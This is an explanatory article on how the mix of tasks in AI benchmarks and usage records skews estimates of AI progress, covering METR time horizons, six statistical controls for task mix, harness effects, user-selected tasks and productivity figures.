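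On the first three measures, the best predictions came from using two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the growth, because several accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. But the results cover only about a year before reasoning models, which could be too little to show a real acceleration.

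The average rate of AI progress depends on which tasks are included. Suppose two kinds of task had been improving equally fast, and progress then became 2.5 times as fast on tasks a program can check but stayed the same on the others. An index in which three-quarters of the tasks were checkable would show progress 2.1 times as fast as before, while an index with only one-quarter would show 1.4 times. Neither figure would describe AI progress in general. The same limit applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast.

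METR has also begun testing work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Adding many such tasks would lower the average score even if the models stayed the same.

### Task features beyond human time

To adjust for the mix, an analyst needs to know which features of a task matter. The time a task takes a human is the obvious candidate, but how well it predicts success also depends on the mix. When a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* removed the short tasks, most of them under a minute, from METR's original data, the share of the variation in average success that human time explained fell from 83% to 51%. Average success still dropped by about the same amount with each doubling of task length (7.6 points, compared with 7.2).

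On other sets of tasks, a rough proxy for human time may not predict a model's success at all. SWE-Lancer is a set of programming jobs with real prices, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success on it, and the METR researcher who wrote the January note doesn't know why.

In June 2026, an analyst looked for features of METR's longer tasks that would explain the remaining variation in performance. The analyst placed GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment and had it answer about 25 yes-or-no questions, including whether an agent could easily check its score, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it. The analyst then compared the answers with how much better or worse four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, did than their time-horizon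 curves predicted.

The features explained very little. The three that the analyst had named in advance as most promising all had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what was expected. Among the rest, only whether known approaches were sufficient had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures.

This is weak evidence that ease of checking and familiarity don't matter. Every task in the suite has an automatic score, so the analysis compared only tasks that were fairly easy to check, and it could have missed an effect that would show up across a wider range. The yes-or-no answers were also crude, and errors in the human times would obscure any pattern. The analyst still believes that agents do better on tasks that are close to their training material or that let them improve a solution step by step.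 Nobody has yet shown that adjusting for these features would make METR's predictions more accurate.

### Six controls

An analyst can remove many effects of task mix by following six steps:

1. Run the models on the same tasks.
2. Weight the results to a fixed mix, chosen in advance.
3. Report each stratum (each kind or difficulty of task) as well as the average.
4. Resample whole families of tasks to calculate the margin of error.
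5. Fit a separate ability score for each domain.
6. Fix the harness and the budget.

Testing models on the same tasks prevents Simpson's paradox and makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks and score 60% and 70%. Both pass 55 tasks, the weaker model alone passes 5, and the stronger alone passes 15. The standard error of the 10-point gap is about 4.4 points, because only the 20 tasks on which the models differ add to it. If the models had attempted separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been 6.7 points, and the gap could easily have been due to chance. However, using the same tasks does not show how the models would compare on tasks outside the set.

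Weighting to a fixed mix makes scores comparable when models have attempted different shares of each kind of task, or stratum. The adjusted score is the sum of w × p over all the strata, where w is a stratum's weight and p is the model's success rate there. Weighting can't supply a success rate for a stratum in which a model has no runs. In AgentRewardBench, a set of recorded web tasks that Huang analysed, Llama 3.3 had no runs on one group of visual tasks, so Huang had to leave that group out of the comparison of all four models.

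Weighting also can't correct bad grading. In the same data, experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, but an automatic judge based on GPT-4o-mini ranked GPT-4o first. Weighting doesn't remove differences within a stratum either. If B's "hard" tasks were harder than A's, B would still look worse than it is.

Reporting results for each stratum can reveal crossovers that an average hides. *EconEvals* (2025) compared models on three kinds of economic decision at three levels of difficulty. Where differences were statistically significant, no model beat another at one level and lost to it at a different one. But each level had only 12 tasks, so modest crossovers could have gone unnoticed. Small strata can also produce apparent crossovers that aren't real. Huang simulated two models, one of which was better in every stratum, and applying a rule that ignored chance led to the wrong conclusion that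 the mix mattered in 47 of 300 trials.

Resampling shows how much a result depends on the particular tasks in a suite. METR draws task families at random, with repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to each new sample and uses the spread of the results as its confidence interval. Starting with families matters because agents tend to pass or fail similar tasks together. METR's 228 tasks belong to about 80 families. If agents always passed or failed every task in a family together, the suite would provide about 80 independent results, and treating them as 228 would make the standard error about 40% too small. Resampling draws only from the suite's own tasks, so it can't account for kinds of work the suite lacks.

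With a separate ability score for each domain, strong results in one don't obscure weak results in another. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while models of the same period could complete software tasks lasting hours, so an average of the two would describe neither accurately. But separate scores require enough tasks in each domain, and even METR's main suite has too few long ones. The analyst also has to decide where one domain ends and another begins, and results by occupation suggest that the name of a field is a poor guide to performance.

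Using the same harness and budget for every model keeps differences in working conditions from being mistaken for differences between models. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, o4-mini scored from 42% to 99% across four run settings. Rankings often vary less than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains that if a new harness stretches and shifts every model's score in the same way, their ranking stays the same.

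The order of models changes when a harness suits some better than others, as in ShellBench, where the same change of harness helped Anthropic's models and hurt OpenAI's. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that METR found no significant differences when it tried Codex and Claude Code in place of its own harnesses. However, METR's intervals are so wide that it could have missed differences as large as ShellBench's. A comparison that uses a fixed harness is therefore repeatable but can still favor some models.

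People with a fixed budget face a similar choice. Of four systems Huang compared on τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often but cost more than o4-mini. Judging by the point where Huang's preferred system changes, o4-mini was the better choice for anyone who valued a successful task at less than about $19.

### When users choose the tasks

None of these controls fully works on records of everyday use, because people choose what to delegate based on what they expect the agent to do well. Suppose a company tracks only tasks that take people two to four hours. Half are clearly specified and half are vague, but the company doesn't record which.

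| | Success on clear tasks | Success on vague tasks | Share of clear tasks | Recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| October, same agent, clearer tasks | 60% | 20% | 80% | 52% |
| October, better agent, vaguer tasks | 70% | 30% | 25% | 40% |

In the first October case, the success rate rises by 12 points even though the agent hasn't changed. In the second, the agent improves by 10 points on both kinds of task, but the success rate stays the same. Weighting by task length can't correct either figure, because the mix changed among tasks of the same length. OpenAI's internal success rates could contain either kind of error.

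Recording more features would help only if they captured the reasons for people's choices, and some of those reasons are hunches. It would be better to run both the old and the new model on a random sample of this month's requests, under the same conditions. The company would then know how much the model had improved on the work people now delegate. The comparison would not cover the tasks people keep for themselves, which may be the ones an agent handles worst.

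Estimates of productivity also depend on which mix of tasks people have in mind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average.

If a researcher spends five hours writing and five hours analysing data, an agent that makes analysis ten times as fast cuts the day's work from ten hours to 5.5, making the researcher about 1.8 times as productive. If the researcher still spends five hours on each, the day's output would have taken 55 hours without the agent, five for the writing and 50 for the analysis, so the researcher seems 5.5 times as productive. Much of the extra analysis may be work that nobody would have thought worth doing without the agent, so the lower figure is the better guide to how much sooner the original project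 will finish.
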